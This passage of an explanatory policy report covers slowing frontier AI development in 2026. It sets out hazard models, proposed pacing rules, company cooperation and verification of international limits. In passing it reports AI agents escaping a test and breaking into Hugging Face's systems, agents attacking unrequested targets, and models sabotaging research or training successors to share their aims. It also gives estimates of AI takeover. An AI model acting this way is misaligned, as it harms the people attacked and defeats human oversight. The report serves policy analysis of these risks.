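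Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about inspections because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI and to be separate from the wider economy. That is truer of a secret military programme than of the companies of 2026, which sell their frontier models and can move chips between serving customers and training. An inspector who found a data centre running at full capacity would still have to work out what the chips were doing.

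## When to slow down, and by what rule

Rivals that agreed to slow down, or a government that ordered its companies to, would still have to decide when to start and what to limit. Both choices depend on how danger adds up over time. Slowing down adds state risk and leaves step risk unchanged, so it makes people safer only if they use the extra months to reduce the danger.

Suppose a company has three more models to build. Training each one adds a hazard of 0.05, and having any of them in use adds 0.01 a month (all these numbers are invented). A total hazard of H gives a chance of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H).

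| Path | Hazard from use | Hazard from steps | Total | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each model in use for 6 months | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 28% |
| Each model in use for 12 months, nothing learned | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.51 | 40% |
| Each model in use for 12 months, research halves every hazard | 0.18 | 0.075 | 0.255 | 23% |

Taking twice as long is worthwhile here only if research removes more than 35 percent of the danger.

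### The argument that faster growth is safer

The same accounting can also favor faster progress. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) starts with a case where the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology. Total risk is then the yearly risk at each level multiplied by the years spent there, summed over all levels. Faster progress shortens the time spent at every level, so it lowers total risk.

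If advanced technology never becomes safe, a catastrophe eventually happens at any speed, so hurrying does not make it more likely. If technology does become safe, hurrying gets us there sooner. Stopping forever is the worst choice, because even a small constant risk leads to catastrophe given enough time. A world that went back to the technology of 1924 might be safer for a while, but it would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the Cold War again.

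Wealth is another reason for speed because, as in Jones's model, people value safety more relative to consumption as they get richer. Sensible governments would therefore accept rising danger while their countries were poor and reduce it once they were rich. In an illustration with a current danger of 0.1 percent a year, the chance of long-term survival is about 65 percent. A sudden jump ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

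In the current version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth makes people richer and safer.

The argument is limited by its assumption that everything affecting the danger speeds up together. In one of the 2024 examples, technology accelerates while safety improves on a fixed schedule, and the chance of survival falls from above zero to zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that supporting vaccines and discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may do more good than changing the speed of all research. Slowing frontier AI while safety research continues is also selective, so their general result gives little reason to oppose it.

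The case for speed is also weaker for step risk. If each experiment is equally dangerous however many others are under way, running them sooner doesn't change the total risk. But if each becomes more dangerous when many run at once, perhaps because a safety team can check only one at a time, faster growth increases step risk. According to a passage from the current version, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), the safest growth rate may then have an upper limit. That rate is still above zero as long as there is any state risk.

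The results about wealth also assume that governments weigh safety against consumption correctly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite work arguing that real policy is far from this ideal, and they accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their conclusion.

In their accounting, a short pause adds little risk. If the danger is 0.1 percent a year, waiting two years adds about 0.2 percentage points. The pause is worthwhile if safety work during those years lowers the risk from AI by even slightly more than that. Waiting would add more risk if the AI models already in use were very dangerous.

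### Four rules for pacing

In August 2026, shortly after the Pacing the Frontier letter, the AI Futures Project published four rules that the US government could impose on American companies. The project had spent less than a week on them and called them tentative.

| Rule | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power serves outside customers | Works only as a stopgap |
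| Minimum shares of computing power | 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for published safety research | Adds most of the extra time at lower levels of capability |
| Lag on research models | Only models at least nine months old may help with AI research | Auditors have to decide what counts as AI research |
| Monthly risk cap | Each company may create at most a 1 percent existential risk per month | Depends on the judgment of the assessors |

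The AI Futures Project suggests starting with a pause, which needs almost no preparation, and working towards the risk cap. In between, the government would choose minimum shares or a lag, but not both.

The proposal would require companies to devote minimum shares of their computing power to uses such as safety research, leaving 5 percent for making models more capable. Auditors would find it hard to tell safety research from other research, so companies would instead have to publish the code and results from the safety share. A company that secretly used this share to improve its products would pay the whole cost and give its competitors the benefit. However, companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them. The AI Futures Project would therefore begin with a minimum safety share of about 5 percent and raise it once the publication rules worked.

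The lag would have the greatest effect when progress was fastest, because a nine-month-old model would be furthest behind the newest one. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself might accept the rule, since they would expect it to have little effect. The rule would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its own aims.

Under the risk cap, outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate how much risk each company was about to create. Unlike the other rules, the cap would reward a company for having good evidence of safety, by letting it move quickly, and for choosing a safer but less efficient method or withdrawing a model that had misbehaved.

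The cap in the example is still very loose. US regulators allow aircraft makers a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, whereas the cap would allow a one-in-a-hundred chance each month of something much worse. Even so, the AI Futures Project doubts that companies could easily meet the cap during a fast takeoff. Companies would also press the assessors for favourable estimates, and a government could use the process to punish a company it disliked. Rules about computing power are cruder, but breaches of them are easier to prove.

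### When to start, and how much time there is

The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should begin roughly when AI fully automates coding. It defines this as the point when companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than stop using AI.

It expects the danger to be greatest late in takeoff, when AI could also help most with safety research and government. Slowing down before coding is automated would delay that milestone more than it would lengthen takeoff. It might also use up some of the American lead of about a year.

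There are also reasons to start sooner. A government that plans to wait may change its mind, or may recognise the milestone only after AI has passed more dangerous ones. Early rules would set a precedent and give officials practice.

The United States' lead over China might not shrink much either. Companies could use the slowdown to protect their models from theft, and the United States could speed up again if China came close to overtaking it.

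Members of the AI Futures Project disagreed about whether aggressive pacing should already have begun in August 2026. Some thought it clearly good, others neutral or only slightly good. They all supported trying a moderate version immediately, such as requiring companies to spend 5 to 20 percent of their computing power on safety research.

### What a month of pause is worth

Gan turns the accounting into a model of takeoff at a leading AI company. Capability rises from 0, when AI fully automates coding, to 1, when it outperforms top experts. At each moment, the monthly hazard is

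(h + k × speed) × e^(−S).

Here h is the monthly hazard of having the current model, k is the hazard of each unit of capability gained, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Both h and k rise as models become more capable. Adding about 0.69 to S halves both kinds of danger, and the added knowledge still reduces the danger from later models. During a pause the speed is zero, so the term with k disappears.

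The numbers in Gan's scenario are subjective estimates. Most come from the AI Futures Project's example of an 18-month takeoff, in which there is a 75 percent chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI. A risk cap lowers this to about 40 percent. Gan also cites much lower estimates of the danger. A forecasting group gives a 25 percent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and AI researchers' median estimates in surveys are 5 to 10 percent.

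The most important number, the productivity of safety research, is even less certain. Gan obtains it by assuming that a year's pause at the start of takeoff would produce the whole fall from 75 to 40 percent. This requires a month of safety research at its usual level to remove 8.3 percent of all later danger.

A short pause then reduces the total hazard, for each month it lasts, by about

m × A − w,

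where m is the safety knowledge gained in a month, A is the hazard still to come, and w is the monthly hazard of standing still. At the start of the scenario this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. One month of pause therefore lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 72 percent.

Near the end of takeoff, the same calculation counts against a pause. Pausing then carries a hazard of about 0.6 a month, or a 45 percent chance of catastrophe in one month, and safety research can reduce little of the danger because most of it has passed. A pause with the usual amount of safety research is worthwhile only if it starts before month 15.9. That deadline moves to month 16.7 if the company transfers its capability researchers' chips to safety research, and to month 14.8 if all its chips serve customers.

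The formula assumes that after a pause, the company resumes exactly the path it left, but the company would have more computing power by then and could move faster.

### Keeping a risk cap and a deadline

Gan shows that a regulator may be unable to keep the monthly danger below a cap while also ensuring that no stage of progress arrives more than a year late.

The scenario caps the hazard at 0.0492 a month for three companies combined, or about 1.6 percent for each. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state risk alone would be 57 times the cap. Safety research would have to halve that risk almost six times to reach the cap. At the assumed productivity, this would take about 17 months if the companies used all their computing power for it. They have 30 months, 18 of takeoff and 12 of permitted delay. If research were less than 57 percent as productive as assumed, no rule could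 satisfy both the cap and the limit on delay.

The policy of doing a year of safety research and then following the original development schedule, which Gan calls "learn-then-replay", comes fairly close to this limit. It works if research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. The chance of catastrophe is 8 percent at that minimum and 2 percent at the assumed productivity. Gan leaves open whether any policy could keep both promises if productivity is between 57 and 69 percent of what was assumed.

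How much customers lose depends on how long takeoff would have lasted at full speed. If it would have lasted three years instead of 18 months, their five-year loss rises from 13 to 43 percent, because they receive nothing for 48 of the 60 months instead of 30.

A company with no customers would also have no revenue to pay for new chips. Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months under every rule. If investment fell during the year of safety research, the company would need a larger share of its chips to return to its schedule, leaving less for safety.

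The policy also assumes that lessons from a weak model will protect people from much stronger ones, which is uncertain for the reasons Soares gave. If half the knowledge became useless during takeoff, the policy would need research to be about 7 percent more productive than assumed, so it would fail in the central case.

### When a later pause is better

If a company waits before pausing, its safety research may be more productive because it has a stronger model to work with, and the results may have less time to become outdated. But a late pause cannot reduce the danger that came before it, and the company spends the pause with a more dangerous model.

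Gan compares start dates for a 12-month pause in which the company moves the computing power it uses for capability research to safety research. The chance of catastrophe without a pause is 75 percent in every row.

| Productivity of safety research by the end of takeoff | Knowledge that stays useful | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk with the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
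| Unchanged | All | 0 | 14.8% | 14.8% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15.2% | 15.2% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 30.6% | 30.6% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30.2% | 27.1% |

In Gan's scenario, an early pause usually does best because what people learn during it reduces all the later danger, even though three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months of full-speed development. A later pause is clearly better only when research becomes more productive and earlier knowledge loses much of its value, and even then waiting nine months lowers the risk by only about three points. These results count against saving most of the safety work for the strongest models, as Bostrom's advice to pause after reaching AGI would do.

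A monthly cap can leave little choice about when to pause. With the technology in the last row and a looser cap of 0.15 a month, a 12-month pause keeps both promises only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. Before then, the knowledge is too weak to protect people from the final models, and after that the company has already broken the cap. A regulator would have to recognise this window of about ten weeks while AI was improving very quickly.

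### If safety research achieves nothing

When research produces no protection, slowing down steadily only prolongs the danger from the models. Gan tests a version of the minimum shares that leaves 7.7 percent of computing power for capability research. This lengthens takeoff from 18 months to 30 and raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A lag on research models does more harm because it adds time near the end, when models are most dangerous. A 21-month lag, which Gan chose because it uses the whole year of permitted delay, raises the chance by 16.8 points.

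An early pause can still help, because computing power grows in the meantime. If the company stops for 12 months at the start, it finishes takeoff only 5.2 months late, because takeoff then takes about 11 months instead of 18. The pause adds a hazard of 0.028 while a fairly safe model is in use, and the faster development afterwards avoids 0.201. The chance of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points, even though nobody learns anything during the pause. A 12-month pause that begins after month 12.8 increases the risk, because the company then spends the year using a much more dangerous model.

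Critics of a pause fear this burst of progress from unused computing power. In Gan's model, the burst lowers the risk because each step is equally dangerous at any speed. But it could raise the risk if taking steps quickly made them more dangerous, a possibility Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for.

### Fixed dates or a fixed level of danger

Rules that set shares of computing power, pauses or lags determine how late AI will arrive, so the level of danger depends on how well safety research goes. A risk cap limits the danger in each month and lets the delay vary. In Gan's model, the cap that delays AI by a year at the assumed research productivity delays it by 25 months if research is half as productive and by 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. A rival a year behind would overtake during both of the longer delays.

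The next table shows how many percentage points each rule changes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe by. In the first two columns, Gan sets every rule to delay progress by at most a year. The last column uses the same settings as the first column.

| Rule | Research as productive as assumed | A quarter as productive | Achieves nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares | −58.6 | −15.3 | +5.4 |
| Pause, with the freed computing power used for safety research | −54.8 | −20.8 | −4.9 |
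| Pause, with all computing power serving customers | −12.3 | −6.4 | −3.6 |
| Lag on research models | −6.8 | +12.1 | +16.8 |
| Monthly risk cap | −10.5 | +24.5 | Not given |

How companies use a pause matters more here than the delay itself. A year-long pause lowers the risk by 54.8 points when the freed computing power goes to safety research, but by only 12.3 when all computing power serves customers, as in the simplest version of the AI Futures Project's pause. That version is therefore one of the weaker options.

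The risk cap, which the AI Futures Project considers the best rule in principle, also does surprisingly badly. In this comparison, the company develops at full speed until it reaches the cap in month 13, and only then moves computing power into safety research. It then has to spend a long time with dangerous models, which brings the total risk to 64.5 percent. Under the same cap, a company that uses learn-then-replay has a total risk of 2 percent because it prepares in advance. A company that stayed exactly at the cap for all 30 months would have a total risk of 77 percent, slightly more than at full speed. A government that adopted a monthly cap would therefore probably also need to limit the total risk, or require safety research before companies came near the cap.

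The comparison is somewhat unfair to the cap. The AI Futures Project supports it partly because it would encourage companies to use safer methods and withdraw misbehaving models, and the companies in Gan's model can do neither. The cap's poor result with weak research also depends on assuming that full speed always carries a 75 percent risk. If weaker research instead makes full speed more dangerous, halving research productivity raises the full-speed risk to 93.5 percent. The cap lowers this to 88.1 percent, but only with almost 33 months of delay.

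### Waiting for a danger threshold

IFP's proposal, by contrast, would slow the riskiest research only after a company crossed a danger threshold set in advance. IFP did not think the level of automation in August 2026 justified this step, but some members of the AI Futures Project would already have started slowing down.

The difference comes partly from how each group reads uncertain evidence. Anthropic's tests suggested that capability began improving faster with its Mythos models, but Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration. IFP also thinks full automation might only keep progress at its current rate. In that case, a rule triggered by AI automating coding could slow companies down without much need, while one triggered by a danger threshold might never take effect. People who disagree about how fast AI will improve could still agree on what to do if it crossed a danger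 threshold.

For policies that governments adopt now, IFP sets five conditions. They should:

- concern only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible;
- cost little, or bring other benefits, if the feared automation never happens;
- avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage; and
- avoid creating a regulator that somebody could easily misuse.

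Better information and testing fit these conditions well. IFP recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would also draft the thresholds. Aggressive pacing by the United States alone fits less well, because it would use up part of the country's lead.

A threshold is useful only if somebody notices in time that a company has crossed it. IFP itself warns that progress could accelerate with little warning, and that in the worst case jumps as large as the one from Claude Mythos could come every week or even every day. In Gan's scenario, AI takes three months to cover the upper half of the range between automated coding and expert-level ability. If officials needed three months to confirm a crossing and agree on a response, they could miss most of the period in which a slowdown would help. They could set the threshold well below the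 dangerous level to allow for this delay, but they would then sometimes slow companies down unnecessarily.

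## Cooperation among companies and between governments

A risk cap or danger threshold that binds only one country's companies gives rival countries time to catch up, so most advocates of pacing also want those countries to cooperate. Cooperation ranges from warning a competitor about a newly found fault to letting foreign inspectors into a data centre.

| Form of cooperation | What the parties exchange | How anyone would notice cheating | What happens if it collapses |
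|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety findings | Warnings, research and reports of incidents | Often nobody would, because a company that hides a finding looks like one that has none | Companies repeat one another's mistakes |
| Joint testing | Access to models, and test results | Testers can find faults only in the models they receive | Each company goes back to checking its own work |
| Conditional promises to stop | A commitment to pause if a danger appears or rivals pause too | Outsiders compare conduct with the promise, usually with little access | The company carries on, and its rivals have less reason to keep their own promises |
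| Common rules under law | Compliance with the same rules | Audits, whistleblowers and court orders | Companies race again, or move the work abroad |
| Verified international limit | Restraint, and access for inspectors | Chip records, inspections and intelligence | Both sides resume with whatever chips they have kept |

### Sharing warnings and testing rivals' models

The two leading American companies cooperated over a danger they had discovered using their own models. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had already told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods and did not name the affected algorithms. The newer "post-quantum" standards do not have these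 weaknesses, and both companies now plan to finish switching to them in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later.

Security researchers call this coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw begins by telling the people who can fix it, and gives attackers as little help as possible in the meantime. The public has to take much of such an announcement on trust. In this case, Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, provided at least one outside check by confirming that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026).

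Cooperation was unusually easy here because both companies depend on the same cryptography, a replacement already existed, and neither had to slow down. They used the occasion to argue against restraint, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That two companies found weaknesses independently supports her view and is also a reason to control who can use such models. Both companies are strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

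Companies have also issued warnings in much larger groups. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 others warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks.

Companies take a greater risk when they test each other's models, because a competitor may find something embarrassing. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI tested two of Anthropic's models and Anthropic tested four of OpenAI's, which let Anthropic compare them with its own. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that Anthropic judged OpenAI's reasoning model o3 better aligned than its own models, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more vulnerable in simulated misuse.

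The tests covered publicly available models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025), so the same arrangement in 2026 would have missed the research prototype involved in the Hugging Face breach. Companies are least willing to show rivals their unreleased models, which are often most in need of an outside check.

### Promises to stop

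*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute in March 2023, is the best-known call for AI companies to pause together. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a public and verifiable way, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading company paused. Elon Musk, one of the most prominent signatories, announced a new AI company, xAI, that July.

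The letter gave companies no way to confirm that their competitors had stopped, so each still had a competitive reason to continue. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), also thinks it came too early. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he recalls that the question in 2023 was what anyone would do with the extra time, and he compares studying the alignment of such weak models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. This is a fair criticism of a pause for alignment research but a weaker one of a pause to prepare institutions, because governments could have spent 2023 developing inspection methods that they still lack.

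In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that came close to building AGI before it did. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years." The promise would replace competition with cooperation late in the race, when the models of racing suggest that companies cut the most corners.

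However, OpenAI's charter lets OpenAI judge whether a rival is close enough to building AGI and shares its values. A company that wants to keep competing can always find fault with a rival's values. And if several companies each believed they had a better-than-even chance of success, the charter would not settle which should help which.

Anthropic made a firmer promise in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026 it dropped that commitment, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It kept a narrower promise to delay development if it believed both that it led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The new policy also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should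 do.

Downes (2026) notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the company has said a pause by one laboratory would only change who the front-runner was. The revised promise fits that reasoning, but it leaves a gap, because when several companies are close together, each can say that it isn't clearly the leader, and nobody has to stop.

### The July statement

Unlike the 2023 letter, the "Pacing the Frontier" statement of July 2026 called only for the tools to slow AI development, so people who disagreed about whether to use them could still sign it.

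By the end of the first day, 1,134 people had signed. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list, shows 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones. Willison (2026) later gave the total as 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who now runs another AI company. Amodei also signed, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026).

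Axios reported that Altman told reporters pacing was "in everyone's interest" and that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's language. This was stronger support from company leaders than the 2023 letter had. But the statement does not commit anyone to anything, and a chief executive who signs it can still approve a larger training run the same day. Representative Josh Gottheimer concluded that voluntary action would not be enough. In *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition* (2026), he backed the letter and called for mandatory rules.

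### From one company's commitment to common rules

In his September essay, Amodei argued that companies should begin to slow down, without halting training. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that the Hugging Face breach showed how a group of AI agents could attack targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that a similar group might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He wrote that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on alignment.

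His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Each company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the same continuing access as employees. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

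Embedded evaluators would fill the main gap in joint testing, because they could examine a model while the company was still training it. They would also let competitors check whether a company was keeping a promise to slow down without seeing one another's secrets. Anthropic immediately committed to this step, and evaluators had started work by November. Amodei hopes other companies will follow because good practices attract staff. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

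Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk responded favourably, but objects that the industry cannot be trusted to regulate itself. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Amodei, called for everyone to slow down. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish them.

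Karpf is right about the penalties. An evaluator whom a company invites in can report a broken promise but cannot stop a training run. Such reports still have some value, because a legislator or rival can act only on a breach that somebody has noticed. In September, Amodei also asked governments to require embedded evaluators. In November, he outlined legislation that would add risk assessments, audits, limits on AI's role in improving itself, and pacing.

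The US government has so far preferred voluntary commitments. On September 29, President Trump and six AI firms signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force.

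Some American states already have binding rules. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), by the lawmakers behind three of these laws, calls the summer's incidents a warning shot. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). That maximum is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company the law covers. The law may reveal incidents sooner, but a fine this small would not persuade a company to give up its lead over competitors.

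### Rules that protect the leaders

Common rules could entrench the companies that are already ahead, because large companies can afford auditors and lawyers more easily than small ones. Laws can reduce this problem by exempting small developers, as New York's does, but how they set the limit also matters.

Suppose one company has 100 units of computing power for training and a challenger has 50. If the rules let each company double its computing power every year, the challenger will always have half as much as the leader. If the rules instead cap both at 100 units, the challenger can catch up while the leader waits. A common cap is therefore fairer to challengers than a common growth limit. But it also makes the race closer, which could be dangerous if the agreement later collapsed, and gives the leader less reason to accept it.

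### Competition law

An agreement between companies to slow down might also be illegal. US antitrust law forbids rivals to agree to restrict what they produce, and agreeing to delay better products is similar. Good intentions are not a reliable defence. In 1978 an engineers' society lost a Supreme Court case in which it argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

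The antitrust risk depends on what companies agree to do. Each company can adopt a safety policy on its own, and exchanging warnings about a flaw restricts nobody's output. Agreeing not to release stronger models before a set date is much riskier. Congress could pass an exemption, or a regulator could impose the limit itself, so that the companies would be obeying the law instead of making a deal. The Defense Production Act also gives companies a defence against antitrust suits when they take part in certain government-sponsored agreements.

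Antitrust law can hinder cooperation on safety, but it also makes it harder for companies to use safety as an excuse to keep prices high or shut out a competitor. A narrow exemption covering only verified safety measures would preserve most of that protection.

### How to verify a limit

Countries that distrust each other need evidence that the other side is keeping its word. A rule about training is easier to check than a rule about owning a model, because a large training run needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, while anyone can copy a finished model onto a few drives.

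*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent approaches to verifying compliance. One relies on security features built into AI chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. A government that defeated one approach would still risk exposure through the others. Much of the technology does not exist yet or has not faced serious attempts to defeat it.

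If inspectors could tell what a chip had been used for, they could check a random sample instead of every chip. Suppose a country declares 100,000 chips and secretly uses 1,000 of them for a banned training run. A random check of 300 chips would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the 1,000. But if the country kept those 1,000 chips in an undeclared building, inspectors would find none of them. Inspectors therefore also need records of how many chips the factories made and where the chips went. Tracking chips is easier because few companies can make advanced AI chips, though those sold before the agreement would be harder to trace.

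### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement

In 2025 Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a full agreement along these lines, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that halted progress towards superintelligence but let people keep using existing AI. The draft sets limits by the number of calculations in a training run:

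- Nobody may carry out a run of more than 10²⁴ calculations.
- Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations may go ahead under monitoring.
- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s must be in a monitored facility.

At 40 percent of their theoretical speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ calculations, so cheating with a group of chips small enough to escape monitoring would be very slow. The 10²⁴ ceiling is also very low. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which finished training in 2022, took about 20 times as many calculations to train.

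Better training methods would gradually weaken the ceiling. If they halved the computing power needed for a given result each year, after five years a legal training run could match one that uses 32 times as much computing power today, which is more than GPT-4 needed. The draft therefore also bans research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. This ban is the most intrusive part of the draft and the hardest to enforce, because people can develop ideas without a data centre. Scher and colleagues believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it now, but acknowledge the political will does not exist.

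### Destroying chips if the deal fails

*AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's plan for a slower transition under an international agreement, proposes destroying chips if the deal fails, to guard against a sudden race using the accumulated supply. A government would then gain much less by breaking the agreement, and its rivals would have less reason to break it first out of fear.

Destroying the chips works as a safeguard only if both sides lose theirs at about the same time. A country that destroyed its own while its rival stalled would put itself at a disadvantage. If the rival could trigger the destruction remotely, the owner would fear sabotage, and if only the owner could trigger it, the rival would doubt that the owner would ever do so. Keeping the chips in a few jointly guarded sites would ease both concerns. A false alarm would still be extremely expensive, and hospitals and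 businesses that relied on the chips would also lose service.

Destroying AI chips would also prevent a sudden race for only a limited time if the chip factories survived. The world's AI computing power tripled in 2025, so about two thirds of the total at the end of that year was new. At that rate of production, factories could replace the whole stock in about 18 months. To prevent a race for longer than that, a plan would have to restrict the factories as well.

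### How much political will each plan needs

A verified agreement may be both the safest option and the least likely. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, compared plans for different levels of political will. The percentages in the paper are his personal judgments.

| Political will | Extra time for safety | Chance of this situation | Chance that AI takes over |
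|---|---|---|---|
| Enough for a strong international agreement | About ten years | 5% | 7% |
| The US government wants to buy time, without such an agreement | One to three years | 10% | 13% |
| The leading company is willing to spend its lead on safety | Two to nine months | 25% | 20% |
| The leading company is mostly unwilling, but 10 to 30 of its staff work seriously on the problem | Very little | 45% | 45% |
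| Almost nobody at the leading company works seriously on it | None | 15% | 75% |

Weighting the risk in each situation by that situation's probability gives an overall risk of about 38 percent. Most of the reduction comes before an international agreement. If a leading company becomes willing to use its lead, the risk falls from 45 to 20 percent, and going from there to a strong agreement lowers it by another 13 points. By these estimates, embedded evaluators and company policies deserve as much attention as treaties.

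That comparison has two limits. The estimates cover only takeover by misaligned AI, so they leave out war and misuse, which an agreement between states might do more to prevent. Also, a company's willingness to use up its lead matters little if it no longer has one, and Greenblatt's figure of two to nine months would shrink if Chinese developers or another American company caught up.

### What the United States and China agreed in autumn 2026

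Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The main agreements on AI came from the September meeting, where the two governments set up a dialogue on its risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for telling each other about serious incidents. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) is the official American account.

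The two sides even used different terms for the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. But the Chinese State Council's announcement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "AI" throughout.

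On November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, the public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out.

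Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is broader than Xi's 2024 understanding with Joe Biden, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. Neither side has explained how the new agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

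None of this limits how fast either country develops AI, and no inspector has gained access. Trump rejected global regulation of AI on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

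The incident channel could still prevent a disaster. If American AI agents escaped from a test and broke into Chinese networks, as OpenAI's agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face's, Chinese officials might mistake the intrusion for a deliberate attack. A believable warning could stop them from retaliating, but it would have to come quickly, and Anthropic took two months to report its model's false tip to the police.

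### Chips and bad faith

*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that new American restrictions on AI chips were already straining relations when Trump and Xi met. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expected the restrictions to test the improvement in relations. Amodei wants the United States to pursue cooperation on safety while keeping its export controls. The controls may lengthen the American lead and so leave more time for safety work, but they also give China reason to suspect that an agreement to slow down is another way to keep it behind. Offering to relax some controls in return for inspections might reduce that suspicion, but the United States would lose part of its lead if the inspections failed.

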